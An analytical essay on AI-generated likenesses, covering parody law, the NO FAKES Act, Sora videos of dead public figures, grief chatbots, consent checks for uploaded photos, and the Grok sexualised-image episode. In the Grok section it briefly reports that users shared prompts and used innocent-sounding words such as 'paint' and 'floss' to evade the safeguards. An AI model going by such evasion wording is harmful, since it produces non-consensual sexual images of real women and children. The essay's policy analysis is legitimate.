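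FIRE, a US free-speech group, applies similar reasoning to AI in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. It points out that existing law already covers fraud, defamation and, in most states, commercial use of a person's likeness. In its view, a new medium doesn't justify a general duty to ask permission first.

This argument is stronger for satire and drama than for journalism. A newspaper doesn't need a minister's permission to print a photo of him leaving a police station, because the photo records something that happened. That justification doesn't apply to a generated photo of the same scene, because it isn't a record of any event.

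A use-based rule also has to take some account of who is in the picture. Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of their coworker Dana as a pig at the office buffet. The cartoon wouldn't deceive anyone, and it isn't sexual or commercial. A prime minister has to put up with such cartoons, but a dozen of them in a work chat could make Dana's life miserable. The operator could add harassment to its list of harmful uses, but it would then have to consider whether the target has any public role, the question that made fame rules so difficult.

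Most of the other test requests are easier. The singer's poster sells tickets, so it needs permission from her and her guardian. Animating the grandmother's photo has none of the harmful effects, so the model can do it. The model would refuse the swimwear edit of the colleague if the operator treats any edit that exposes more of someone's body as sexualising. Whether it should show the prime minister asleep in parliament depends on what counts as parody, and courts have used several tests for that.

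### Three legal tests

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake drinks advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. It carried a small-print disclaimer saying it shouldn't be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably believe the story, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't win such damages over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact, made with actual malice. The Court refused to make outrageousness the test because that would let jurors punish whatever offended their own tastes. If a model refused "offensive" pictures of politicians, its refusals would likewise depend on taste.

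In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members were long dead. The court asked whether the likeness was raw material for something new or the "very sum and substance" of the work. It found Saderup's drawing skilful but simply a faithful portrait, unlike Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits, which it thought made a point about fame. This test belongs to the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a likeness, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone was deceived.

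The EU's test for parody comes from copyright law. Johan Deckmyn, a Flemish nationalist politician, handed out calendars whose cover imitated a well-known comic book. His cover showed the mayor of Ghent throwing coins to people who included veiled women and people of colour. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ from it noticeably, and express humour or mockery. It needn't make fun of the work it imitates. But national courts must also weigh the copyright owner's interests, including a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

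Applying *Deckmyn* to a likeness means treating the real person as the original work, which is an awkward fit because a face isn't a copyrighted work. But Denmark's proposed deepfake rules would be part of its Copyright Act and allow parody, so Danish courts might well use a similar test.

### The prime minister drawn and filmed

Suppose the user asks for a depiction of the sleeping prime minister twice, first as a cartoon and then as a realistic video. In this table, content "passes" a test if it has the quality the test checks for.

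| Version | *Falwell*: would anyone take it as fact? | *Comedy III*: is the likeness transformed? | *Deckmyn*: does it evoke, differ and mock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | Passes | Passes if it exaggerates or comments | Passes |
| Realistic video without a label | Fails, because politicians do doze off | Unclear | Probably fails, because it doesn't differ noticeably from real footage |
| The same video with a clear label | Passes | Still unclear | Probably passes |
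| The labelled video, reposted without its label | Fails for the new viewers | Still unclear | Probably fails for the new viewers |

Failing the *Falwell* test doesn't by itself make the video illegal. The prime minister would still have to prove actual malice and show that the fake footage of him napping harmed his reputation.

The *Comedy III* column is unclear because courts disagree about how much a new setting transforms a realistic likeness. In 2011 a California appeals court ruled against the makers of a video game that showed the band No Doubt as lifelike figures performing rock songs. The band was doing in the game what it was famous for. A prime minister asleep on the front bench is in his usual setting but not doing his usual work, so lawyers could argue either side. The test might not apply if the user shared the video without selling anything.

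Whether a video deceives people depends on its plausibility as well as its realism. A lifelike video of the prime minister asleep on a dragon's hoard would pass *Falwell* without a label, because nobody would believe it. A realistic video of the prime minister napping fails because it is also plausible. A label can prevent the deception only while it stays attached, and someone other than the video's creator may remove it.

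In July 2024, the YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted an imitation campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had marked the video as a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without saying so. Many viewers would have recognised the joke anyway, but with a subtler parody they would have needed the label to know it was one.

### Court rulings on political deepfakes

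California passed two laws that September, after its governor said that such videos should be illegal. One of them, AB 2839, banned knowingly spreading materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. It allowed satire that carried a label in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He noted that the label would have filled Kohls's screen and obscured the joke. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

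Mendez also rejected the companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He did so because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for most of what users post, so that ruling is little help in judging parody.

Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, whose law covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe. In January 2025 a federal judge denied his request to block it, partly because he labelled his videos as parodies, so the law didn't seem to threaten him. The judge didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but the ruling suggests that a statute built on the *Falwell* question doesn't restrict labelled parody, whereas California's version interfered with the parody itself.

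These cases draw on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Munshi (2025), in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, cites the law professor Marc Blitz's view that deepfakes are therefore protected by default, although governments may restrict some. By September 2025, 46 states had passed laws against sexual deepfakes, and these laws have fared much better in court than laws against political ones.

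The First Amendment restrains governments, so an operator can refuse to make a political deepfake that no state could ban. The rulings don't determine what an operator's policy should be, but they show how hard it is to write a rule that stops deceptive videos and still allows jokes, even for a legislature with lawyers and months to draft it.

### The exceptions in the NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's NO FAKES Act makes consent the default and exempts certain uses. The version introduced in May 2026 exempts digital replicas in genuine news and sports coverage if they are relevant to the story. It also exempts documentary and biographical portrayals, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and fleeting appearances. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

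The bill applies only to highly realistic content, so the cartoon of the prime minister doesn't need an exemption, but the video does. A documentary loses its exemption if it gives the false impression that the person really took part. The satire exemption has no such condition, so a realistic video of the sleeping prime minister could fool people and still qualify, if a court accepted that it was "bona fide" satire and "consistent with the public interest".

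The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* calls the decision unanimous, but Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that it was a voice vote. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Lee thought the draft might chill lawful expression, while Padilla said the latest changes had improved it substantially. The lead sponsor, Chris Coons, called the bill a "real compromise" after long talks with the groups affected. YouTube, TikTok and more than 16,000 people who signed an open letter from SAG-AFTRA supported it.

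The critics mainly object that platforms would remove lawful content before any court considered an exemption. Under the bill, a person who finds an unauthorised replica can notify the platform, which avoids liability by removing it promptly. EFF, the digital rights group, joined the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and others in a letter urging the committee not to advance the bill in its current form. They argued that platforms would delete content before checking whether it was allowed, because the bill doesn't protect a platform that misjudges whether something is satire. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill creates "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content.

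The introduced text supports the critics on this point. It limits damages for a platform that reasonably believed a video wasn't a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed the video was satire. Even at the $25,000 rate for services that act in good faith, a platform that saw a 10% chance of losing would face an expected cost of $2,500, plus legal fees, for leaving one joke online. Removing the joke would cost it almost nothing. Support from YouTube and TikTok doesn't answer this objection, because excessive removal mainly harms their users.

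The bill has safeguards against false notices. Anyone who knowingly sends one would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider in good faith whether an exemption applies is treated as knowing the notice is false. People whose videos are removed can send a counter-notice, but they must sign it before a notary. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, by which time a joke about a recent debate will be stale, and it can choose not to restore the video at all. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that the penalties are too weak to deter malicious complaints. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the similar system for copyright complaints, where studies estimate that anywhere from 5% to 70% of notices are false or improper.

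Trendacosta goes too far in warning that platforms would have to filter for anything that might be a replica. The bill as introduced requires them to block later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of a specific reported file, and it otherwise imposes no duty to monitor. But even this narrow filter ignores context, so it would also block a fact-checker's repost of the same file explaining that it was fake.

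The wording of the exemptions is also disputed. The Cato Institute objects that they form a closed list, and that "bona fide" and "public interest" are limits the First Amendment doesn't contain. It reports that Senator Peter Welch told the committee the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". But the bill also exempts criticism, so an attack advertisement might qualify even if it isn't satire. If a co-sponsor of the bill reads the exemptions this narrowly, politicians who receive bad publicity will probably do the same.

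In its best-known example, written about the 2025 version, FIRE imagined a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing her class a realistic video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 bill as introduced excludes accredited non-profit schools and their staff when they have no commercial purpose. That exclusion would seem to cover her lesson, but it might not cover her if she posted the video on her own channel.

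### An unknown audience

A platform that receives a complaint can examine the post, its caption and the replies, but a model has only the request. As with Dana's handshake picture, the finished file won't show what the user means to do with it. Asking the user doesn't help much, because someone who wants to mislead voters can say it's a joke.

Most users who ask for a realistic video of the prime minister asleep are probably joking, but that isn't enough to justify making it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 such users want a joke and 50 want to mislead. If each joke reaches 200 people and each deception 20,000, the jokes get 190,000 views and the deceptions get a million. About 84% of the views would then come from the 5% of users who wanted to mislead.

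Jokes can also deceive people by accident. In March 2023 a man in Chicago used Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a fashionable white puffer jacket. He made it for fun, but many people thought it was real. The picture did little harm, but checking his intentions would not have predicted that it would deceive people.

One reply is to put a visible label on everything realistic. This would help viewers who see the original and let the user keep the joke. But people can crop or cover a label, and 404 Media reported in October 2025 that tools for removing Sora's watermark were widespread within days of the app's launch. A label too large to crop would raise Mendez's objection that it drowns out the joke. Marks hidden in the file can help a platform that checks for them, but not a voter looking at a screenshot.

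Limiting realism works better, because a picture keeps its style when someone reposts it. The model could offer the prime minister as a cartoon or a puppet and refuse the lifelike version. But that would also stop some good satire. In 2020 the creators of *South Park* released *Sassy Justice*, a comedy that used deepfakes to put Donald Trump's face on a flamboyant local news reporter. It was funny partly because the face was convincing, and the situation was too silly for anyone to mistake it for news.

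Under a narrower rule, the model would refuse only content that is both realistic and plausible. It would allow *Sassy Justice* and the dragon's hoard but not the ordinary nap, and it could suggest a change instead of refusing. For example, it could offer to show the prime minister in the chamber wearing striped pyjamas and clutching a teddy bear. Those details would tell viewers that the picture isn't real, and they would be harder to remove than a caption. The model would sometimes misjudge what people find believable, as the Pope's jacket shows, so it should be stricter where a mistake would matter more, such as with a candidate's supposed confession in the week of an election.

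The billionaire's monologue is harder to protect this way, because someone can cut a long joke into short pieces. Two minutes of absurd boasting would fool nobody, but one sentence about closing a factory, in an exact copy of his voice, could sound like news. Text has a milder version of this problem, since people can pass off an invented quotation as real. The model could exaggerate the voice, as human impressionists usually do, so that even a five-second clip sounds like someone making fun of him.

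## The dead, their families and their estates

A dead person can't complain about a clone of their voice or have lawyers demand its removal, so someone else has to decide what they would have minded and whether it still matters.

OpenAI faced this problem within days of launching Sora 2 in September 2025. The app's opt-in rule covered living people, but OpenAI's system card didn't mention the dead. The company told PCMag that it would "allow the generation of historical figures", according to Futurism.

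### The videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

Sora users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* describes one video in which he makes monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and another in which he wrestles Malcolm X. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why developers weren't showing the care they would want for their own families.

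On October 7, Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014. "It's NOT what he'd want," she wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Bernice King agreed and asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr.

OpenAI first offered to block videos of public figures who were "recently deceased" if their estates asked, but didn't tell Axios what "recently" meant. On October 16, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr., who had been dead for 57 years, announced a pause on videos of him. This time OpenAI offered the opt-out to estates without mentioning how recently the person had died. According to CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*, the joint statement recognised "strong free speech interests"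 in depicting historical figures but added that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control".

OpenAI can't fully honour both principles. Free speech about historical figures matters most when their families dislike what people are saying, since few families object to a flattering tribute. If the family has the final say, users have permission only until someone complains. The principles could coexist if families controlled only some content, such as realistic video, while anyone could draw a cartoon or write a monologue. The family's control could also end after a certain number of years. The statement included no such limits.

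Bernice King argued that many of the videos were "foolishness" and "never rose to the level of free speech" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). Her objection is easy to sympathise with, but the US Supreme Court refused to let offensiveness decide the Falwell parody case, and an operator that banned foolishness would have to block a lot of comedy. A use-based rule against racist content would have stopped the monkey noises without involving the estate, though it might not have stopped the wrestling match, which was only silly.

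The opt-out also came late. Fortune (2025) reports that limits on videos of King, Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers followed protests by estates and an actors' union. OpenAI has since closed the Sora app, and its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives no rule for the dead or their estates.

### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us, because death isn't present while we exist, and once it is, we no longer exist. If harm requires someone who exists to suffer it, no video can harm King. A model that followed this view would consider only living people, such as viewers who might be deceived, relatives who might be hurt and Black people whom the racist videos degraded. It could animate someone who left no relatives or friends, provided the result misled nobody.

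People seem able to suffer harms they never notice, which is a difficulty for Epicurus. If a user makes a sexual picture of a colleague and shows it around the office, most people would say he has wronged her even if she never finds out. This example doesn't settle whether the dead can be harmed, though, because the colleague exists, unlike King.

In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), George Pitcher argued that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as they were when alive, not the corpse or a ghost. He denied that this requires later events to change the past. If the world were destroyed during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, he wrote, it would be true even during Reagan's presidency that Reagan was the second-to-last US president. The later event would make this true without causing anything to happen earlier. In the same way, a fake video in 2025 could make it true during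 King's life that his good name would be abused.

Joel Feinberg reached a similar view in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. He also distinguished between satisfying a want, which produces a feeling, and fulfilling it, which only requires the wanted thing to happen. A mother who wants her children to be safe can't feel satisfied after her death, but what happens to them can still fulfil or defeat her want. Feinberg thought a person's interest in their reputation could survive them, and he accepted Pitcher's account of whom the harm affects.

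On this view, a model should try to follow what the person wanted. Relatives can help establish what that was, but they don't have the right to substitute their own wishes. The person may also have wanted to be depicted. James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader, agreed before his death in 2024 to let Lucasfilm recreate his voice with AI, so refusing to use it in a new *Star Wars* film out of respect for the dead would go against his decision.

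Pitcher's argument has no time limit. If a video can harm King as he was in 1968, one made today can presumably harm Cleopatra as she was in 30 BC. But it is hard to know what she would have minded, and few people have strong wishes about whether strangers will joke about them two thousand years after their death.

Other philosophers think the wrong is done to living people. Ernest Partridge argued in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981) that the dead have no interests, but that the living have reason to maintain the practice of respecting dead people's wishes because they want others to respect their own. This is a good reason for operators to let people record instructions for after their death, whether or not Pitcher is right.

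Relatives can also be harmed directly. OECD's *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the harm from the Sora videos as psychological. SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026) reports that within two days of the singer's death in August 2026, YouTube was promoting videos with fabricated pictures of her in a hospital gown. Her sister Stella wrote that the volume of AI material had been "challenging to absorb and or ignore". If a restriction is meant to protect grieving relatives, it should be strictest soon after a death and should hardly apply to a picture that stays on one person's phone.

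### How long legal rights last

Laws on dead people's likenesses differ mainly in whom they cover and for how long. The table includes two proposed laws.

| Jurisdiction or bill | Whom it covers | Years after death |
|---|---|---|
| California | People whose likeness had commercial value when they died | 70 |
| New York | Performers and others with a commercially valuable likeness who lived in the state when they died | 40 |
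| Indiana | People whose likeness has commercial value | 100 |
| Tennessee | Anyone | 10, then for as long as commercial use continues |
| Germany | Anyone, for publishing their picture | 10, with some protection of dignity for longer |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Anyone | 10, renewable up to 70 |
| Danish draft | Anyone | 50 |
| Wisconsin | Living people only | 0 |

New York's posthumous right of publicity covers only people who died after its law took effect in May 2021. The UK has no general right of publicity, and families there can't sue for defamation on behalf of a dead relative. The EU's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, though member states may add their own rules.

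In the US, whether the right to control commercial use of a person's likeness survives their death often depends on where they had their legal home. Marilyn Monroe died at her house in Los Angeles in 1962, but her estate told the tax authorities that her legal home was New York, which reduced its California taxes. In 2012 a federal appeals court held the estate to that position. When she died, New York law ended the right at death, so her heirs had none to enforce. Martin Luther King Jr. lived in Georgia, whose Supreme Court ruled in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of him, that the right survives death even if the person never made money from it. A model can't work this out from a prompt, and an operator that applies one worldwide rule will be stricter than the law in some places and looser in others.

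The right in the U.S. Senate's NO FAKES Act would also cover people who have already died. Heirs would hold it for ten years and could then renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. To renew, they would have to register with the Copyright Office and swear that someone had made authorised public use of the person's likeness in the previous two years. The Office would keep a public online directory of registrations. For people who died at least ten years before the bill became law, the committee's version would give heirs 90 days after the law takes effect to register, if they can show recent authorised use.

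The renewal condition prevents heirs from holding on to a likeness that nobody uses. In the original text, though, a family that wanted no one to exploit a dead actor's likeness could keep the right only by letting someone do so. The committee softened this by letting the sale of a recording or film in which the person is recognisable satisfy the condition, so Robin Williams's films would be enough. A grandmother who never appeared in anything for sale would still lose protection after ten years unless her family used her likeness publicly.

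Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30, 2026, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### When the person, the family and the estate disagree

Operators should not treat families and estates as interchangeable, as OpenAI's statement almost did, because the two can disagree, as they did in King's case. In 2014 the estate, then controlled by his two sons, went to court to obtain his Nobel Peace Prize medal and travelling Bible from Bernice King, who opposed the estate's plan to sell them. In 2018 the estate licensed a recording of one of his sermons for a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks, although King had warned in the same sermon about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars to impress their neighbours. The King Center, which Bernice King runs, said it had not approved the advertisement.

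An estate's permission is weak evidence of what the person wanted. Estates have a legitimate commercial interest, since heirs may depend on the income, and estates can afford lawyers to pursue misuse. But that interest also gives an estate a reason to approve a lucrative advertisement the person would have hated, and to block a free documentary that competes with one it has licensed.

Robin Williams left clearer instructions than most people. He restricted commercial use of his likeness until 2039, 25 years after his death, and left the rights to a charitable foundation. In *Stop Making AI Videos of Robin Williams!*, Kayleigh Donaldson (2026) calls AI videos of him particularly gross because he was explicit about not wanting such use. His restriction doesn't clearly apply to a fan's free tribute, but his daughter's plea helps to cover that case. The model has good reason to refuse when both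 a person's recorded wishes and a close relative's objection weigh against a request.

If a dead person's recorded wishes conflict with those of their family or estate, the recorded wishes should normally count for more. A son who finds his mother's AI voice unbearable has a claim to avoid hearing it, but not a right to cancel a project she agreed to. An estate's commercial permission shouldn't override the person's recorded refusal. Even recorded wishes need limits, though. A politician shouldn't be able to forbid all mockery after his death, just as a living prime minister shouldn't be able to veto cartoons.

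### People with nobody to object, and people with the wrong defenders

An estate opt-out protects only people who have someone to use it, a criticism PC Gamer makes of OpenAI's policy. A murder victim with no surviving relatives has no one to opt out for them, although a user could turn their death into entertainment as easily as a celebrity's. Protecting these people needs rules about how likenesses are used. An operator could refuse realistic depictions of how a private person died, even if no one has complained.

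There is little reason to ask descendants for permission to depict someone who died centuries ago, because after ten generations a person could have hundreds of descendants, none of whom knew them. The remaining concerns are historical accuracy and respect for communities who regard the person as sacred or as an ancestor. A model could animate Henry VIII's portrait for a museum without permission but refuse to create a fake photo of a relic or a fabricated confession meant to pass as a historical document.

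Objections from heirs or admirers of people who committed atrocities are the hardest to dismiss politely. In 2012 the artist Eugenio Merino exhibited a figure of the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco inside a drinks refrigerator. The Francisco Franco National Foundation sued him for damaging Franco's honour and lost. Under OpenAI's October 2025 wording, an authorised representative of a dictator could apparently request the same opt-out as the King estate. Operators should reject such requests about anyone who held great public power. Bernice King pointed out that her father was never an elected official, which suggests a similar limit.

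The absence of a veto shouldn't make every request acceptable. In 2024 users circulated AI-generated English versions of Adolf Hitler's speeches, in something close to his own voice, and some presented him as misunderstood. These versions were dangerous as propaganda, regardless of how his relatives felt. A model can provide a written translation of a speech for a history class without producing persuasive new audio of him. Survivors and victims' families also have a better claim to be heard about such material than the perpetrator's heirs.

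### Animating or imitating a dead relative

A permissive policy seems easier to defend when people want a likeness for private mourning. In 2021 the genealogy company MyHeritage launched Deep Nostalgia, which made people in old photographs blink, smile and turn their heads. The company initially left out speech to discourage people from making deepfakes of the living. A few seconds of silent movement also convey very little about the person and attribute no opinions to them.

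A chatbot that imitates a dead woman makes thousands of claims about what she would say. The model can learn her phrases and some of her history from letters and messages the user supplies, but it has to invent the rest. It might tell the user that she forgives something she never forgave, or reveal a secret that the woman had confided in a message about an aunt. The aunt may still be alive, so even a private chatbot can affect someone outside the conversation.

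Evidence on whether these chatbots help is thin. Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots (*The "Conversation" about Loss*, 2023). The mourners generally found the chatbots helpful, for example in saying things they hadn't managed to say before the death. They understood that they were talking to software. Some felt better able to deal with other people afterwards, which is evidence that such tools don't always isolate the bereaved.

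But these people had chosen to use the technology and were willing to discuss it. Even if the researchers had picked ten users at random and the chatbots had seriously harmed one user in ten, they would have had about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of interviewing nobody who was harmed. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but it is similar to the proportion of bereaved adults who develop prolonged grief, a condition of intense, disabling longing that persists for many months. A 2017 meta-analysis by Marie Lundorff and colleagues estimated that proportion at 9.8%. Ten interviews can't show whether people with prolonged grief would benefit most from a chatbot or be the most likely to become dependent on one.

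The business models behind chatbots of the dead could do more harm than the technology. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a woman who makes a chatbot of her grandmother. When her free trial of the premium service ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery company in her grandmother's voice. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest restricting such services to adults, making it clear that the user is talking to an AI, and giving people a dignified way to retire a chatbot. Operators should also forbid advertising and messages that plead with the user to come back. These limits seem worthwhile even though researchers don't yet know how often the chatbots cause harm, because they take little away from someone who finds a chatbot comforting.

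Some families want to use the imitation in public. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting her brother, Christopher Pelkey. Another driver had shot him dead in Arizona in 2021. The court saw the video at the killer's sentencing in 2025, and in it Pelkey's likeness offered forgiveness in words Wales had written. She said she wasn't ready to forgive the man herself but believed her brother would have been.

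The video was labeled as AI-generated, and Wales may well have judged her brother correctly. But if she had read the same statement in her own voice, the judge would have heard a sister's opinion about a dead man. The likeness made her opinion feel like his testimony. That may comfort a family at home, but in court it can influence someone's punishment.

### Choosing a rule for the dead

A fixed period of protection is the easiest rule to apply to famous people, because their dates of death are public, but its length is hard to choose. Bernice King was five when her father died. A ten-year period would have ended when she was 15, and Denmark's 50-year period would have expired in 2018, before anyone made the Sora videos. A 70-year period would last until 2038. That would cover most people's children, but if it applied to every depiction, it would also keep much of the twentieth century out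 of history lessons and satire.

Requiring an estate's approval in advance would have prevented the Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. It would also let estates control history and charge users for access to it, and it would rule out depicting anyone whose estate doesn't exist or never replies. An opt-out would allow those depictions, but it lets the first humiliating videos spread before the family can act. If the only limits were on how a likeness is used, no one would need to find the heirs, though a daughter's objection to a harmless but distressing video would not count.

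| Rule | New King speech for a lesson | Animating the grandmother's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years' protection | Allowed since 1978 | Depends on when she died |
| Seventy years' protection | Blocked until 2038 without permission | Probably blocked without permission |
| Estate opt-in | Blocked unless the estate agrees | Blocked unless someone proves authority |
| Estate opt-out | Blocked if the estate's objection still applies | Allowed |
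| Limits on use alone | Depends on realism and the words | Allowed |

Separate rules for public and private use work better than any one of these approaches. For realistic public videos of someone who died within the last 70 years, the operator could follow the person's recorded wishes and let close relatives object, with exceptions for people who held great power. It could also add a short opt-in period after each death, perhaps a year, so that families don't have to search for fake hospital pictures while planning a funeral. The rules for cartoons, text and clearly fictional scenes would depend only on how they are used.

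Under that policy, the model wouldn't make the realistic King video over his daughter's objection. The teacher's purpose is good, but the students would watch King say things he never said, and a clip could easily spread beyond the classroom. The model could instead write an imagined speech with notes on which ideas came from King, or illustrate one of his real speeches. The teacher can also play a recording of him.

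If a user asks the model to animate a photo of his dead grandmother so that she smiles gently, the model should do it. He might be lying about the relationship, but a stranger could gain little from the smile, and demanding a death certificate and proof of kinship would make asking pointless for nearly everyone. If he then asks the model to imitate her voice telling the family that she wanted him to have the house, the model should refuse.

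## Uploaded photos of private people

The grandmother's portrait and the picture of the colleague in swimwear both start from an uploaded photo of someone who isn't in the conversation. The model usually can't tell who that person is. Most people who upload a photo want something harmless, such as better lighting or a silly hat. An operator that refused every unfamiliar face would disappoint nearly all its users, but the few it would stop can do a lot of damage with one photo.

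Mai and colleagues describe detecting whether a generated image shows a real, identifiable person as an open problem, because existing guidance doesn't specify how similar the image and the person must be. Edited photos mostly avoid this problem because they keep the original face. The operator can assume that any realistic face in an upload belongs to a real person, and concentrate on whether that person would agree to the edit.

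### Evidence that the person agrees

The cheapest evidence is the user's word. It may be a remark in the chat or an attestation, which is a declaration, usually a ticked box, that the people in the photo have agreed. Its value depends on how differently honest and dishonest users behave:

odds of consent after a tick = odds before × P(tick | consent) / P(tick | no consent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of users who have permission tick the box confirming it, and 95% of users without permission tick it too. Users with permission are then only 1.04 times as likely to tick it, so the operator learns almost nothing from a tick. The box may still prompt a thoughtless user to ask the person in the photo first, and it gives the operator a clear reason to ban someone who lied.

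In a live check, the user records a short video and the system compares their face with the uploaded photo. A match is good evidence that the user is the person shown, which is all the operator needs if someone wants to see themselves with a beard. The check doesn't help with photos of anyone else, even a friend who has agreed.

For those photos, the operator could ask the subject to confirm. But the user would have to supply the contact details, and a dishonest user could give a second account of their own, so whoever confirms would also need to pass a live check. Confirmation requests also create a new way to harass people. A stranger could have the operator message a woman asking her to approve a picture of herself in a bikini. The operator could prevent this by contacting only people who already accept messages from the user. Meta's tagging feature had the opposite fault because it did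 not notify account holders at all.

Finally, the operator can limit what anyone may do to an uploaded face, whatever the user claims. These limits protect people who have never heard of the service, but they also stop a swimwear model from editing her own pictures.

Sora's rules of March 2026 combined two of these methods. Users had to attest that the people in a photo had agreed, and OpenAI then applied stricter limits than it did to people who had recorded themselves for the app's "characters" feature. Shared videos made from such photos always carried a watermark. OpenAI didn't publish the limits, so it is hard to judge whether they were strict enough. Still, the principle that users should be able to do less when the evidence of consent is weaker is sound.

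### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok came to offer almost none of this protection. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image model that was better at preserving the original person's face. On December 23–24 it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users. People could also reply to a photo and tell the Grok account what to change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread, so a user could make and publish a fake of a stranger in one step.

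Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Some of the pictures showed women drenched in fluid or holding sex toys. The targets included people who appeared to be ordinary users, as well as actresses and influencers. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on prompts. According to X and xAI, some used innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss" to get around the safeguards.

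Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The share of uploads that are harmless evidently depends on what people think a tool will let them do.

X and xAI told the Commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, but their main technical restrictions came more than ten days later. On January 8, they limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. xAI says it also stopped the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people that day, and extended the block to Grok's other versions on January 14. X then announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

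The paywall made users easier to identify but did not show whether their subjects had agreed. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, said that people could easily give false details and use temporary payment methods (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator targeted by users, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The later block worked better, but Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, though it largely ignored requests for bikinis. Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual content, including pictures of a male reporter who tested them on himself.

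### How many images Grok made

Three estimates of the number of sexualised images used different methods. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, analysed a random sample with the help of AI. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined one day of the Grok account's output.

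| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | 525,000, scaled up to 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images of women, men or children (65%) |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's images | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour (85%) |

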